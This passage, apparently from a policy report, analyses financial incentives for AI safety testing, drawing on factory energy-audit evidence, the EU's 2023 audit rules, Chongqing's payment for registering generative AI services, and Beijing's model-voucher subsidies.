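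Many factories would turn down a $10,000 improvement that saves $4,000 a year, even though it would pay for itself in two and a half years and then make a profit. Anderson and Newell also found that factories responded about 40% more strongly to a project's initial cost than to its annual savings. A subsidy toward the initial cost may therefore achieve more than an equal increase in the savings.

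The study can't show how many of the projects the factories would have carried out without an assessment. But it shows how much a test's value depends on whether the firm acts on the results. Suppose an AI evaluation has a 2% chance of finding a fault that would cause $5 billion in harm. The evaluation is worth $100 million to society if the developer always fixes what it finds, and $50 million if the developer does so half the time.

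AI developers may be less willing to act than the factories were, since fixing a safety fault rarely pays for itself the way an energy upgrade does. But a written warning about a catastrophic fault is much harder to ignore than advice about a boiler, especially if a court might see it later.

The EU's 2023 revision is meant to make companies act on their audits. They must draw up a plan based on the recommendations and publish the share they carry out. An AI law could include a similar rule at little cost, although publishing the details of an unfixed fault could help attackers. A single percentage would also give trivial and vital fixes equal weight.

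### Cash for registered models in China

Some local governments in China offer money alongside a national AI requirement. Under national rules from 2023, companies that offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must carry out a safety assessment and register with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China runs the system and regularly publishes lists of registered services, as Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2025) records.

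In December 2025 Chongqing's Commission of Economy and Information Technology published a software industry policy that offers 500,000 yuan, about $70,000, to companies in the city that obtain this registration for the first time. Because payment depends on registration, a company that ran a thorough assessment, found a serious problem and withdrew its model would receive nothing.

The scheme can reward passing because the state has decided what counts as a pass. For example, a 2024 technical standard requires at least 90% of a model's answers to a sample of test questions to be acceptable. The test mainly covers content such as political material and discrimination, not whether a model could help someone build a weapon. A government can evidently set a usable pass mark by decree, but this doesn't show how well the test measures danger.

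Chongqing's payment probably leads to little extra testing, since companies need the registration anyway to offer such a service to the public. The policy's stated purpose is to develop the local software industry, and the reward may mostly influence where a company registers. The $70,000 could still help a small company pay for its first assessment, but it would be trivial for a frontier developer.

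Beijing subsidises customers for using AI models that are on the national register. Under its "model voucher" scheme, the city's Bureau of Economy and Information Technology offers companies, schools and hospitals up to 50% of what they spend on access to another company's registered model, with a limit of 5 million yuan per company each year. This resembles Arbel's credit for buyers of certified AI, though his rate is only 10%.

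Officials can easily check the registration condition by looking the model up. But a subsidy for buyers encourages safer models only if customers could otherwise choose unregistered ones, and most leading Chinese models are registered. Beijing's vouchers therefore probably increase AI use much more than they improve safety.
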